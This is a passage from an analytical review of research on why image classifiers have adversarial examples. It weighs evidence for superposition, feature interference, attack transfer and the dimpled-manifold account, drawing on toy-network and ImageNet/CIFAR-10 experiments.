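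Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a small task in which they could control the overlap. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network has to pass this information for *k* classes through only *m* hidden units. The L2 perturbation that most raises class *b*'s logit relative to class *a*'s is then proportional to

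*W*ᵀ(*w*_b − *w*_a)

Here *W* maps the input to the hidden units, and *w*_a and *w*_b are the weights that turn the hidden units into the two logits. PGD's perturbations had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, or angles of about 14 to 23 degrees, while random perturbations had a cosine of zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because the formula is the gradient of the gap between two logits in a linear network, and we would expect PGD to follow that gradient whether or not features overlap. Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

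Experiments on the same task give unusually clear evidence about transfer. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together, then compared networks trained from different random initializations.

| Inputs active together | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| In pairs | 33% |
| In one pattern across all classes | 98% |

Stronger correlations in the data made the networks' feature arrangements more similar. If two networks' arrangements differ only by a rotation, the formula gives the same attack direction for both. In this setting, the structure of the data therefore determines the direction of the nearest boundary between two classes, so attacks transfer between networks.

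The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the logits of a vision transformer and predicted how an attack that changes the output from one class to another, such as truck to car, would affect the other classes' logits. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. But with only two units, the changes in the truck and car logits largely determine the changes in the other eight. Any perturbation that moved the output from truck to car would produce a similar pattern, so the correlation is little evidence of which pixel changes are the smallest that do so.

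Widening the layer also didn't make the network robust. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255 was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Overlap in the last layer is therefore not the main reason this network is easy to attack, although features may overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

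They also tried two attacks that don't use the model's gradients on the toy task, Square Attack and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small changes to the input. With 90 classes and 30 hidden units, the average cosine between the perturbation and the predicted direction was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack. All three attacks' perturbations pointed partly in the predicted direction, but Square Attack's average cosine corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees.

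Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. A one-step L2 attack did more damage when the features overlapped more, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. However, the network has no classes and therefore no decision boundary, so they measured damage as reconstruction error.

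On ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which is indirect evidence of less overlap between features. The table gives the average number of active features for unaltered and attacked images.

| Layer | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
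|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD activated 2.8 times the usual number of features in the last stage, while FGSM hardly changed the number. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that builds up through the layers. But PGD also tends to go much farther past the boundary, which could activate more features in the last stage, which feeds the logits.

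### Where each account puts the nearest boundary

The dimpled manifold account of Shamir and colleagues (2021) assumes that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image space. The decision boundary runs close to this surface and bends gently around the training images, forming dimples. The shortest perturbation should therefore leave the surface almost at a right angle.

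Apparent support for this prediction is easy to find, because even a random perturbation would be about 80 degrees from the surface if the surface had 100 dimensions near a CIFAR-10 image. The relabelling experiment is also hard to explain on this account, unless the direction away from the surface depends on the new class in a way that other networks can learn. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to leave the surface too, because natural images don't activate features in the same combinations. Showing that perturbations leave the surface therefore isn't enough to decide between the accounts.

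| Account | Direction of the nearest boundary point | Would the shortest perturbation transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Towards patterns found in real images of another class | Yes, if the networks learned the same patterns |
| Adversarial bugs | Towards a peculiarity of one network | Rarely |
| Superposition | In a linear network, along the difference between two classes' weights, mapped back to the input | Yes, if the networks arrange their features alike |
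| Dimpled manifold | Nearly perpendicular to the surface of natural images | Yes, if the networks form similar dimples |

The accounts differ most in their predictions about the shortest perturbations, but the experiments on features used mainly PGD and single gradient steps, which usually go past the boundary. A better test would run several strong minimum-norm attacks on networks trained from different random initializations. If the shortest perturbations pointed in similar directions across networks, that would support a cause in the data. If they agreed across attacks on one network but changed whenever it was retrained, the nearest boundary would more likely be the result of a bug.
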